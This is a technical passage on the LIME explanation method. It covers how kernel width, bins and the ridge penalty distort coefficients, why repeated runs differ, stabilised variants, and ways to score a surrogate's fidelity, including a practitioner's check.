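Both means are weighted by the kernel. The coefficient vanishes when they are equal, which happens when the weighted samples centre on the middle of the bin. As the kernel narrows, that centre moves from the average of the data towards the input's own value. If the middle of the bin lies between the two, the centre must pass through it at some width. That width is given by

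σ² = s² · (x − m) / (m − μ)

where x is the input's value, m is the middle of its bin, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the data.

Suppose a feature has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a slope of 10, and the input's value is 0.5. With four bins, the input's bin runs from 0 to about 0.67, so its middle is 0.34. The formula gives the following coefficients.

| Kernel width | Coefficient |
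|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.7 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 |
| very wide | 4.3 |

At a width of 0.3, most of the nearby samples outside the bin lie just above it. The model's mean output is higher for the samples outside the bin than for those inside, so the coefficient is negative even though the output always rises with this feature.

The standard software avoids this problem because it measures distance between on/off strings. Every value outside the input's bin therefore loses the same amount of weight, and narrowing the kernel doesn't change either mean. In their later paper, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model being explained is linear, the width has no effect on LIME's coefficients under the default weights, though the choice of bins can still reduce them to zero. They suggested basing the weights on actual values as a possible remedy for the false importance that distant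 bins can create, but this would bring back the vanishing feature.

### Why the surrogate misses the input itself

The surrogate is usually wrong even at the input it explains. Its input is a string of ones, which is the same for every row in the same bins. If the model is linear, the surrogate's output for that string is the model's output at the weighted average of those rows. In the example above, the average value inside the bin at a width of 1 is 0.33, while the input's value is 0.5. With a slope of 10, this feature alone makes the surrogate's output 1.7 too low.

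Errors from different features can cancel, but only by coincidence. In 100 repetitions of Garreau and von Luxburg's two-feature experiment, the errors clustered around the non-zero value their theory predicted, so more samples don't remove the error. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using the error as a hint about how far to trust the explanation. This is easy to do because the software returns the surrogate's output for the input, which anyone can compare with the model's.

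### When almost nothing carries weight

In the two-superpixel example, a narrower kernel better described what happens when one superpixel is hidden. With a real photograph, there may be no samples close enough to the original for a narrow kernel to use. LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half, so an image with 60 superpixels usually loses between 22 and 38 of them. The chance that a sample loses at most one is about 5 in 100 million billion. Nearby samples are easier to get for text, because LIME is as likely to remove one word as any other number of words.

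The ridge penalty is negligible in ordinary use, but here it makes the fit worse. When LIME explains the two-superpixel detector with 1,000 samples, a width of 0.25 and, again, Euclidean distance, about 500 samples have exactly one superpixel hidden, but their combined weight is only 0.00006. Coefficients of 1 would fit these samples perfectly but add a penalty of 2, while coefficients of zero would add no penalty and a loss of only 0.00006. The regression therefore returns almost exactly zero for both superpixels, though without the penalty both coefficients would be close to 1.

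Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue in *OptiLIME* that LIME should not use a ridge penalty. Ridge regression helps with noisy data, but LIME's data come straight from the model and contain no noise. The paper also shows that the default penalty severely distorts the fit at small widths.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found the same collapse in explanations of a random forest trained on wine data, with the bins switched off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, because the input itself held nearly all the weight and a constant fits a single point perfectly. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. They call it a paradox that more local explanations were less faithful, since LIME assumes that a model becomes simpler close to the input.

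They trace the problem to two features of LIME. It draws the samples without regard to the width and weights them afterwards. And for images, no sample can be closer to the original than one with a whole superpixel missing. Their repair, s-LIME (smoothed LIME), removes both limits. Instead of being on or off, a superpixel can be partly faded:

new pixel = (1 − z) · replacement + z · original

For each superpixel, s-LIME draws z at random between 1 − σ and 1. With σ = 0.1, every superpixel keeps at least 90% of its original colour. For tabular data, s-LIME adds bell-shaped noise of size σ to the input's values. All samples have equal weight, so a smaller σ brings them closer to the input without leaving most of them unused. If the model is smooth, the coefficients approach its gradient as σ approaches zero.

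The researchers compared the two methods at the widths that gave each its best average R².

| Model and data | R² with LIME | R² with s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| VGG-16, handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ResNet, time series (FordA) | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression, criminal records (Compas) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Neural network, criminal records (Compas) | 0.31 | 0.79 |
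| Random forest, criminal records (Compas) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each method's R² is computed on its own samples, and small changes are easier to fit than missing superpixels, so part of the gain may come from an easier task. A second test, on a logistic regression for criminal records, avoids this problem because the researchers knew which features the model used. LIME recovered 52% of those features on average, and s-LIME recovered all of them.

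The main limit of s-LIME is that its very local explanations are empty for forests and decision trees. The outputs of these models change only in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues advise a larger width or a rule-based surrogate for such models. s-LIME also doesn't work on text, because a word can't be partly present. It still needs a width, and the best width varies by input. For three inputs to the same neural network, the best values were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

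Fading a superpixel also tests something different from hiding it. If the two-superpixel detector's output falls smoothly as either superpixel fades, s-LIME gives both a coefficient of about 1. If the output stays the same under slight fading and drops to 0 only when a superpixel is half gone, s-LIME gives both a coefficient of zero at a small width, even though hiding either one completely would still reduce the output to 0.

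### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws new samples for each run, so two runs on the same input give somewhat different coefficients. Halving this noise takes four times as many samples. For the two-superpixel detector with equal weights, a coefficient typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05 with 100 samples and by about 0.016 with 1,000.

LIME's coefficients vary between runs because the linear surrogate doesn't fit the model exactly. If the model were exactly linear in the superpixels, any sufficiently varied set of samples would give the same coefficients. When the fit is poor, the coefficients depend on which samples are drawn. Large differences between runs can therefore indicate a poor fit, too few samples, or both.

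LIME needs more samples when there are more features. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients for an image stabilise once the number of samples exceeds a bound that grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. Doubling the superpixels multiplies the bound by 128, and narrowing the kernel raises it exponentially. That many samples is certain to be enough, but far fewer may do in practice.

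Choosing a short list of features adds another source of variation, since a tiny change in either of two nearly equal coefficients can decide which feature makes the list. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times to explain a random forest's prediction for one patient in a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples and a list of five features in each run. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists.

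### How researchers measure stability

The most common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ignores order, so Zhou and colleagues computed it separately for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to five. For the top feature alone, each pair of runs scores either 1 or 0, so the average is the share of pairs that agree.

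Kendall's W measures agreement between whole rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) uses two scores, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. The Variables Stability Index measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether a feature gets similar coefficients each time.

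Some papers use "stable" in a different sense. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its non-linear variant is more stable than LIME, but it measures how much the surrogate's error varies from one input to another. A method could score well on this measure and still give different features in every run.

Measuring the noise also helps when comparing settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) first measured how much LIME's explanations vary when only the random seed changes, using 5,000 samples and 12 features. It then counted a difference between two ways of preparing the data only if that difference exceeded the variation between seeds.

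### What the stabilised variants gain

Of the 48 variants that Knab and colleagues list, 20 address stability. One of them is S-LIME (stabilized LIME) by Zhou and colleagues, which is unrelated to s-LIME despite the name. It keeps LIME's samples and weights but decides automatically how many samples to draw. Each time the regression is about to add a feature, S-LIME checks whether the best candidate's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. If so, it starts again with more samples:

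n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

Here n is the current number of samples, p is the estimated chance that a new draw would reverse the order, α is the highest such chance the user will accept, and each Z is the point on a standard normal curve that matches p or α. With 1,000 samples, p = 0.2 and α = 0.05, S-LIME would draw about 3,800.

The table shows the Jaccard index averaged over pairs of runs, from a total of 20, for one patient in the breast cancer data and one in a dataset for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The sepsis model was a recurrent neural network that read 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, so LIME had 600 features to choose from.

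| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

On the breast cancer data, LIME always found the same top two features but often swapped their order, a mild instability. On the sepsis data, two runs agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time. However, the comparison overstates S-LIME's advantage, because LIME had 1,000 samples, a fifth of the software's default for tables, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. Ordinary LIME would also have been much more stable with that many samples, but S-LIME adds a way to tell when to stop sampling.

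GLIME reduces the noise by building the weights into the sampling, so that every sample counts equally. Tan, Tian and Li (*GLIME*, 2023) tested this by explaining a network's predictions for 100 photographs, with ten random seeds each, and comparing the top 20 superpixels across seeds. At a width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, and its R² was close to zero. Two versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

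These results probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary users. Tan and colleagues use the software's default width of 0.25, but their formula uses Euclidean distance, while the software uses cosine distance for images. An image with 10 of its 20 superpixels hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ under their formula and 0.50 in the software. In the *ABLE* paper's comparison on tabular data, GLIME was only slightly more stable than LIME.

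It is also unclear what stability means for one of the two versions. According to the paper's formula, this version keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), so at a width of σ = 0.25 it has about a 1 in 9 million chance of hiding any given superpixel. For an image with 60 superpixels, 400 samples would almost certainly all be the intact photograph. Runs on such samples would agree perfectly but contain no information about the model.

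OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, looks for a better width instead. On a toy model with one feature, they found that a wider kernel made LIME more stable but lowered its R². The user therefore sets a minimum R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. In the researchers' example, this took 60 trial runs, 20 at random widths and 40 to refine the search. Zhou and colleagues point out that choosing the width this way doesn't reduce the noise at any given width.

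The trade-off may also not hold for other models. For the two inputs that Gaudel and colleagues plotted from their wine forest, the surrogate explained at most 60% of the variation at any width. A user who required an R² of 0.9 would find no suitable width, which is at least a clear warning.

Realistic samples don't guarantee stability either. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran three methods ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. Ordinary LIME's rankings agreed most from run to run, with a mean Kendall's W of 0.889. LILI and LIME-G, two variants that fill hidden superpixels with realistic content, scored 0.852 and 0.723.

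### Stable explanations that are wrong

The simplest way to make LIME perfectly repeatable is to fix the random seed, but every run then repeats the same sampling errors. A variant called DLIME also gives identical results each time, because it replaces the random samples with real training examples from a cluster near the input. Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the model badly where the training data are sparse.

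Drawing more samples is better than fixing the seed because it reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't reduce errors from the width, the bins or the linear formula. In the experiment with f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ at a width of 0.53, more samples only bring the second feature's coefficient closer to zero. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn about their own sepsis results that a linear formula with a few features may not suit a recurrent network, however consistently S-LIME selects those features. For the two-superpixel detector with equal weights, a million samples would make nearly every run give 0.50 to within about 0.001, but hiding either superpixel would still lower the output by 1.

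## Measuring how closely the surrogate follows the model

More samples can't fix a surrogate that has the wrong form or covers the wrong neighbourhood, but anyone who can query the model can measure how far off the surrogate is. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted users to see such an estimate. They thought it could also help people choose between kinds of surrogate. For example, a user might switch to decision trees for a dataset that linear formulas fit badly. They left choosing between surrogates for later work because linear ones had done well in their experiments.

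The software calculates an R² for each fit but doesn't display it. The LIME documentation lists options for showing the model's predicted probabilities in the charts, but none for showing R². A programmer can look up the score, but a doctor who receives only the finished chart can't tell whether the fit was good.

For images, the score also applies to the full formula, although the software displays only part of it. If a formula with 60 terms has an R² of 0.8, the five superpixels that the software highlights by default could have a much lower R² on their own. For text and tables, the software avoids this problem by first picking up to ten features and then fitting the final formula to those.

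### Squared error, RMSE and R²

The simplest score is the average squared error, which is LIME's loss divided by the total weight of the samples:

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z)

Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the same units as the model's output. For a classifier, an RMSE of 0.1 means that the surrogate typically misses the model's probability by about ten percentage points. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* computes the RMSE within a maximum radius of the input:

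RMSE = √[ (1/m) · Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² ]

Here m is the number of test samples, 50,000 in that paper. The samples need no weights because the researchers draw more of them where the kernel would give a higher weight.

A surrogate can have a low RMSE without capturing any of the variation in the model's output. Suppose that a model outputs 0.98 for half the samples in a region and 1.00 for the other half. A surrogate that always outputs 0.99 has an RMSE of only 0.01, but its R² is 0 because it contains no information about what makes the output rise or fall. In another region, the model's outputs might have a standard deviation of 0.4. A surrogate with an RMSE of 0.2 there has an R² of 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75. Its errors are 20 times as large as the first surrogate's, yet it explains much more of the variation in the model's output. It makes sense to report both numbers, since RMSE measures how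 large the errors are and R² shows whether the features helped at all.

R² has no lower limit. As *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* points out, a negative value means the surrogate does worse than a constant prediction.

### Why the test needs new samples and a stated region

The R² that LIME returns is too favourable because it is calculated on the same samples used for fitting. With p features and n equally weighted samples, least squares achieves an average R² of p/(n − 1) even if the model's outputs are unrelated to the features. For 60 superpixels, that is 0.06 with the default 1,000 samples and 0.61 with 100. A narrow kernel has much the same effect as a small sample because it gives most samples almost no weight.

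The score on the fitting samples can't fall below zero, because LIME could have chosen a constant as its formula. A surrogate can do worse than a constant on new samples, but only a test on those samples can show this.

New samples remove this bias, but the result still depends on the distribution they are drawn from. Burger separates the fitting distribution, from which LIME draws its perturbed samples, from the evaluation distribution, which describes the inputs used to measure fidelity and their frequencies. The two can differ, so a fidelity score is incomplete without a stated evaluation distribution.

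For the detector that needs both superpixels, a very wide kernel gave each superpixel a coefficient of 0.5, and a very narrow one gave each a coefficient of 1. The table shows the R² of both surrogates in two regions, with equal weights within each region.

| Surrogate | Intact image and the two with one superpixel hidden | All four images |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of 0.5, intercept −0.25 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
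| Coefficients of 1, intercept −1 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

The second surrogate matches the detector exactly in the first region. In the other region it fits worse than a constant, because it outputs −1 for the image with both superpixels hidden, where the detector outputs 0. Both scores are correct. The second surrogate is the better choice for finding out what happens when one superpixel is hidden, and the first is better for studying all four images.

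LIME's samples can represent the area around the input poorly. According to the documentation, when the bins are switched off, LIME by default centres its samples for a table on the average of each column instead of on the input. If the input is an unusual patient, very few samples will resemble that patient, and a score computed on them will mostly measure how well the surrogate fits people nearer the average. The "sample_around_instance" option centres the samples on the input.

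### Three regions and the questions they answer

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed a standard form for documenting explanation methods and filled one in for LIME. Under "soundness", their word for how truthful an explanation is about the model, they ask for the mean squared error around the input, around the closest part of the model's decision boundary, and over a whole dataset, such as the training data.

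These errors can differ greatly for the same surrogate. Suppose a model uses one feature and outputs 0.9 when its value is below 3 and 0.1 when it is above. For an input of 1, a surrogate that always outputs 0.9 has no error within a distance of 2. Near the boundary at 3, where half the samples lie on each side, its mean squared error is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. If 30% of the training data lie above 3, its mean squared error over the whole dataset is 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.19.

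The surrogate correctly shows that small changes to this input don't change the model's prediction. But it would badly mislead a loan applicant who wanted to know what to change, because the change that matters lies outside the region where the surrogate fits the model. That applicant needs to know the error near the decision boundary. The error over the whole dataset matters to anyone tempted to apply one person's explanation to everyone else, a practice Sokol and Flach warn against for LIME.

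### LEAF and agreement on the predicted class

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, built LEAF, a software framework that scores explanations of tabular data from LIME and SHAP. Its main fidelity measure compares predicted classes instead of probabilities. LEAF draws samples around the input in the way the LIME paper prescribes and uses the F1 score to measure how often the surrogate and the model assign the same class:

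F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of samples that both the surrogate and the model assign to the class of interest. FP is the number that only the surrogate assigns to it, and FN is the number that only the model does. The score is 1 when the two match perfectly.

F1 ignores the size of the errors, so a surrogate that outputs 0.51 counts as agreeing fully with a model that outputs 0.99. A constant surrogate can also score high. If the model puts 90% of the samples in the class, a surrogate that puts every sample there has an F1 of 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. As with RMSE, the score means little without a constant surrogate's score for comparison.

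LEAF also measures how closely the surrogate matches the model at the input itself. This score, called local concordance, is 1 minus the absolute difference between the surrogate's output and the model's, or 0 if that difference exceeds 1. The score uses only the features shown to the user. This affects SHAP, whose values add up exactly to the model's output if the user keeps all of them, but not if the user keeps only the top few.

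In one example, a random forest used ten personality traits and similar features to predict whether someone frequently consumed caffeine. It gave one person a probability of 0.72. The researchers ran each method 50 times and kept four features. SHAP's four values totaled 0.67.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the class around the input (F1) | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Agreement at the input itself (local concordance) | 0.78 | 0.949 |

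LIME was more faithful around the input, but SHAP was more faithful at the input itself. The first row also favours LIME by design, as Amparore and colleagues acknowledge, because the test samples come from the neighbourhood on which LIME, unlike SHAP, minimises its error.

Another LEAF score, prescriptivity, tests whether the explanation would help someone change the outcome. LEAF finds the closest point at which the surrogate's output crosses 0.5 and queries the model there. The score is 1 if the model also outputs 0.5, and 0 if the model outputs 0 or 1. This resembles the test near the boundary that Sokol and Flach ask for, but LEAF uses the surrogate's boundary, which may differ from the model's.

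For a fictional 49-year-old smoker with a predicted heart risk of 0.81, LEAF proposed new values for SHAP's top three features, including a cut in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. With these values, the model's output was about 0.49, almost exactly on the boundary. Amparore and colleagues picked this case for its high score. On the caffeine data, explanations of neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models usually scored poorly on this test.

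Fidelity also depended heavily on the kind of model. Amparore and colleagues explained predictions for 100 people from each of six kinds of model trained on the caffeine data. LIME achieved high fidelity only for the linear model, the logistic model and the random forest. Both LIME and SHAP did very badly on the neural network and the support vector machine, and allowing more features in the explanation hardly helped. Those two models were the most accurate, at 90.4% and 92.5%, while the linear and logistic models, which least needed explaining, reached only about 58%.

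### Burger's test near a decision boundary

A surrogate can fit well on average but badly close to the input. In the first of three experiments, Burger measured how large this effect can be. The data were 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, with some random noise. Burger trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units on them, then searched a grid of 400 by 400 points for those where the network gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities, between 0.49 and 0.51. Burger picked 50 of these points at random as the inputs to explain.

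For each input, Burger generated 3,000 samples by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates, then fitted a surrogate to them. The surrogate was a logistic regression, which has a straight boundary but, unlike LIME's usual formula, always outputs a number between 0 and 1. Burger then drew 4,500 new samples in the same way, sorted them by distance from the input, and compared the surrogate's probabilities with the network's.

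| Distance from the input | Share of test samples | Mean squared error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate's squared error was about twice as high close to the input as it was overall (an RMSE of 0.33 against 0.23). At the 50 inputs themselves, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate's estimate was off by 0.19 on average.

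The overall error is low because it is an average weighted by the number of samples in each zone:

0.043 × 0.1094 + 0.174 × 0.0838 + 0.783 × 0.0437 ≈ 0.0047 + 0.0146 + 0.0342 = 0.0535

The small difference from 0.0536 comes from rounding. The zone closest to the input contributes only 0.0047, about 9% of the total. Doubling the error there would raise the overall figure only to about 0.058, a change that someone looking at that figure alone would hardly notice.

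Even fewer samples fall in the closest zone when the table has more columns. With ten columns, each given the same bell-shaped noise, only about 1.5 samples in a billion would land within 0.3 of the input. An ordinary batch will contain none, so testing the surrogate there requires drawing samples specifically from that zone.

### Comparing the surrogate with a constant

The last column of the table is Burger's Target-Model Skill (TMS), which borrows an idea from weather forecasting, where a forecast earns credit only for beating a simple reference such as the seasonal average:

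TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

D(g, f) is the mean squared difference between the surrogate g and the model f over the evaluation distribution, and D(r, f) is the same quantity for a reference r. A TMS of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference, and a negative value means it is worse. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average probability over the fitting samples. The surrogate's error was about 74% lower than the constant's over all distances, but only about 26% lower close to the input.

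TMS with a constant reference is nearly the same as R², except that R² uses the constant that best fits the tested region, while Burger's constant comes from the whole neighbourhood. R² is stricter, so it would have averaged at most 0.258 in the closest zone. The reference can also be something other than a constant. When a paper reports how much a new variant reduces LIME's error, the result is a kind of skill score with LIME as the reference, and it doesn't show whether either method beats a constant.

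When a model outputs probabilities, the squared error between the surrogate and the model can be read as a difference in Brier score. The Brier score rates a forecast by its squared distance from what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.9, the surrogate gives it 0.7, and the event occurs 90% of the time. The surrogate's average Brier score is then worse than the model's by (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the squared error no longer equals this difference, but it still measures how closely the surrogate copies the model.

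The score also depends on whether the surrogate is compared with the model's decisions or its probabilities. Burger first trained the surrogates on the network's yes-or-no decisions, then repeated the experiment with its probabilities. The error close to the input hardly changed (0.1093), so the information lost by training on decisions did not cause the poor fit. But when Burger scored the first set of surrogates against decisions instead of probabilities, their error in the closest zone was 0.2025, nearly twice as high. LIME packages also differ in how they train the surrogate. According to its documentation, eli5, an alternative implementation, trains a classifier by default, whereas the original package fits a regression to the model's probabilities. Scores from the two may therefore not be comparable.

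The experiment proves that a surrogate can score well overall and still fit poorly near the input, but not that this usually happens. Burger chose inputs on the decision boundary, where a network's output tends to change quickly and a surrogate fitted to a wide area fits worst. For an input deep inside one class, the fit could instead be better near the input than overall. The surrogates also gave all fitting samples equal weight. LIME's kernel would have given nearer samples more weight, though only slightly more with the default width for tables.

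Burger tested LIME's own fit in a later experiment, with a random forest trained on US census records. For each of 250 people, Burger compared the surrogate with the forest on the 50 most similar real people in data that neither had used. With LIME's own sampler and no bins, the mean squared error was 0.0172. It fell to 0.0064 when Burger kept LIME's fitting procedure but gave it resampled records of similar people. The second surrogate had an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of records that the test used. For a user who wants to know how the model treats similar people, that is a reason to fit the surrogate to such records. Also, 18% of the LIME surrogates' outputs for these people were below 0 or above 1, so they could not be probabilities.

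### What nonlinear surrogates gain and cost

If a straight line fits badly, a more flexible surrogate may fit better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the linear formula with a spline, which joins straight pieces at points called knots, so a feature's effect can differ between ranges of its values. Its method, HF-LIME, also draws its samples directly from a ball around the input. LEMON, an earlier method, uses the same kind of sampling but keeps the linear formula, so comparing the two shows what the spline adds.

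The researchers tested 90 combinations of five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths. On average, HF-LIME's RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's, and LEMON's was 47% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, with no change to the linear formula. The table below averages the paper's results over the five datasets at LIME's default kernel width.

| Model | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
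|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.396 | 0.162 | 0.134 |
| Random forest | 0.299 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| Neural network | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.241 |

The spline made a clear difference for random forests but almost none for neural networks. LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in two of the 90 combinations, both with neural networks.

LIME's error for neural networks was remarkably high. Because the model outputs probabilities, a surrogate that always outputs 0.5 has an RMSE of at most 0.5. LIME's RMSE was above 0.5 in 14 of the 90 combinations, so it did worse than this constant surrogate. This is probably because LIME sampled from the whole range of the data, while the test used only samples around the input. HF-LIME and LEMON fitted their surrogates to the same kind of samples that the test used. The comparison is still fair to the extent that LIME's kernel is meant to focus on the region around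 the input.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a different flexible surrogate. It first fits an ordinary decision tree, then converts the tree into a small neural network with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and adjusts all the splits together to match the model. The researchers used it to explain a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets. The table shows the mean R². GLIME, the variant that builds the weights into the sampling, keeps the linear formula.

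| Dataset | LIME, linear | GLIME, linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
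| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat ordinary LIME on seven of the eight datasets. The largest gain was on the California housing data, where both linear methods scored far lower. It did worse than both linear methods on the Ames housing data, which has 80 columns. Averaged over all eight datasets, R² was 0.51 for LIME, 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree, so better sampling again accounts for more than half of the gain over LIME.

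The advantage of flexible surrogates grew with the model's complexity. When the black-box network had three or more hidden layers, the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2, while the neural tree's remained much higher. These scores may somewhat overstate the neural tree's fidelity, because the paper's definition of fidelity doesn't require test samples separate from the fitting samples, and a flexible surrogate benefits more than a linear one from being tested on the samples it was fitted to.

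Flexible surrogates also take longer to fit and can vary more between runs. On the digits data, the similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816 with the neural tree.

The loss of readability is harder to measure, and neither paper's experiments include people who had to use the explanations. HF-LIME reduces its spline to one number per feature by combining the coefficients of all the pieces that involve that feature. That number leaves out the knots, so a user can't calculate the surrogate's output from it. It could even hide a feature. A spline can represent a straight line with a slope of 2 as two pieces that meet at a knot, with coefficients of 2 and −2. Simply adding these would give zero, even though the feature matters everywhere.

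The neural tree has a similar problem: a rule read off a single path only approximates the surrogate that had the high R². The paper presents the tree as readable because a user can follow a path from the root to a leaf, as in an ordinary tree. But an ordinary split outputs 1 for every value above its threshold, while a gradual split with the paper's setting initially outputs only 0.46 for a value 0.5 above it, so the input goes partly down both branches. In both cases, the fidelity score measures the full surrogate, but the user sees a simplified version that nobody has scored. A fair comparison with LIME would score the version the user sees, as LEAF does when it counts only the displayed features.

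### A test that a practitioner can run

Burger recommends specifying the intended inputs first, then scoring the surrogate on new samples both across the neighbourhood and near the input. Suppose a filter has labelled a message with 50 distinct words as abusive, LIME has returned ten words with coefficients, and a moderator wants to know whether to believe this explanation. The check needs access to the filter and 450 queries, plus about 5,000 more for each new run of LIME in the last step.

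1. State the claim. Here it could be that if someone deletes up to three words from the message, the filter's output changes by the sum of their coefficients, with words outside the list counting as zero.
2. Choose the region that matches the claim, which in this case is all copies of the message with one, two or three words missing. LIME removes anywhere from one to 50 words with equal probability, so only 6% of its own samples lie in this region.
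3. Draw new samples. The moderator can pick 200 copies with two words missing and 200 with three, then query both the filter and the surrogate on each. The surrogate should use only the ten displayed words.
4. Compare with a constant. The moderator calculates the surrogate's mean squared error and that of a constant equal to the filter's average output over the same copies. If these are 0.008 and 0.020, the skill is 1 − 0.008/0.020 = 0.6.
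5. Score the surrogate near the input. Only 50 copies have exactly one word missing, so the moderator can test them all. If the surrogate's error there is 0.009 and the constant's is 0.010, the skill is only 0.1, and the coefficients are a poor guide to the effect of single words.
6. Repeat with new seeds. The moderator runs LIME ten more times and scores every surrogate on the same copies, so that any differences come from LIME and not from the test.

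In the fourth step, the filter's average over LIME's own samples would be too easy a constant to beat, because many of those copies have lost most of their words and the filter may no longer classify them as abusive. Some of the 50 copies in the fifth step will also have been among the 5,000 samples LIME used for fitting, but this makes little difference when LIME has fitted only ten coefficients.

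No single skill score separates good explanations from bad ones in every application. Burger argues that the acceptable error depends on what the explanation is for and how serious a mistake would be. A skill of 0.6 may be enough for a developer looking for stray header words, but not for a moderator who has to tell a user which word got a message blocked. If the surrogate fails in the fifth step, the moderator doesn't need a better one to identify that word, because the 50 queries already show how much the output changes when each word is deleted.

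## Checking highlighted features against known models and by removal

Fidelity scores test the surrogate's outputs, but most users look only at the highlighted features and conclude that the model uses them. Researchers have tested that conclusion by applying LIME to models whose features they could read and to models that had to use a planted cue, and by removing the highlighted features from the input.

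### Models whose features are known

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2016 with glass-box models. They took 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, and trained classifiers on 1,600 of each to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifiers were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, restricted so that neither used more than ten words for any review. LIME then listed ten words for each of the 400 remaining reviews, and the researchers calculated its recall:

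recall = words the model uses that LIME also lists / all words the model uses

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets. Picking ten words at random from a review with 100 distinct words would give an average recall of 10%. The greedy method, which removes one word at a time, did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can find words that matter only in combination.

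The conditions suited LIME. It used 15,000 samples per review, three times the software's default, and its list was long enough to include every word the model used. Deleting any other word had no effect on these models, so the words that mattered stood out. A neural network may use every word a little, which leaves no clear gap between used and unused words.

Recall also ignores the size and sign of the coefficients, as well as any irrelevant features in the explanation. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to its output for "superb" and subtracts 0.1 for "slow". An explanation that swaps these two coefficients still has a recall of 100%. So does a list of ten words that includes both of these and eight that the model ignores. In the earlier example of the linear model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME's recall was perfect, although its coefficients made one feature look almost three times as important as the other.

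Another of the 2016 experiments did depend on the size and sign of the coefficients. The researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, removed them from each review, and recorded whether the model's prediction changed. A simulated user tried to predict this by subtracting the coefficients of the untrustworthy words from LIME's formula. LIME beat three other methods on both datasets and all four kinds of model, including a random forest of 1,000 trees, which is too complex to interpret directly. But two of those methods were at a disadvantage because their simulated users could not do this subtraction and instead distrusted a prediction whenever any untrustworthy word appeared in its explanation.

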